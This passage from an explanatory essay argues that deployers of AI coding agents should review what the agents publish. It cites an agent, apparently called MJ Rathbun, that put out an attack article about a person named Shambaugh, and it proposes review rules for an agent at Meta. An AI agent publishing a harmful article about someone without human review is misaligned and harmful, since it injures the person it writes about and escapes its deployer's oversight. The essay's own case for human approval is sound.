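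But the agent could have done nearly all of its coding without publishing anything about anyone. Suppose it writes 60 technical comments and six articles a week, and each article takes five minutes to read. Reviewing the articles would take half an hour a week, and the agent could keep coding during the review. MJ Rathbun's deployer planned to read the blog anyway, so reading the articles before publication would only have delayed them, and few people need an agent's blog posts urgently.

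A more serious objection is that the deployer would have approved the attack without reading it. Someone who tells an agent not to ask is a poor choice of reviewer, even for only six drafts a week. But approval would at least have made responsibility clearer, because a deployer who had clicked "publish" under an article about Shambaugh could not say they had never seen it.

Reviewing an agent's writing can be a greater burden for companies. If Meta's engineers had to approve every answer from an agent, some colleagues would wait longer for help, even though most of the answers might be fine. Meta could still let the agent post directly about routine matters and hold for review any advice that would change who can see user data. This rule would sometimes miss a dangerous answer, so the systems that protect the data should also require a second approval before anyone can act on the advice.

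Deployers save some of their time by shifting work to other people. Matplotlib's volunteers have to read what agents submit, which is why they ask for a person who understands the code. The Register also spoke to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl and recently ended its payments for bug reports to remove the incentive to send in poor ones, many of them written with AI. Stenberg thinks people sent most of the reports, not agents, but his volunteers still had to read them. A deployer who has no time to read six articles a week can still let an agent fix bugs without letting it publish a blog.
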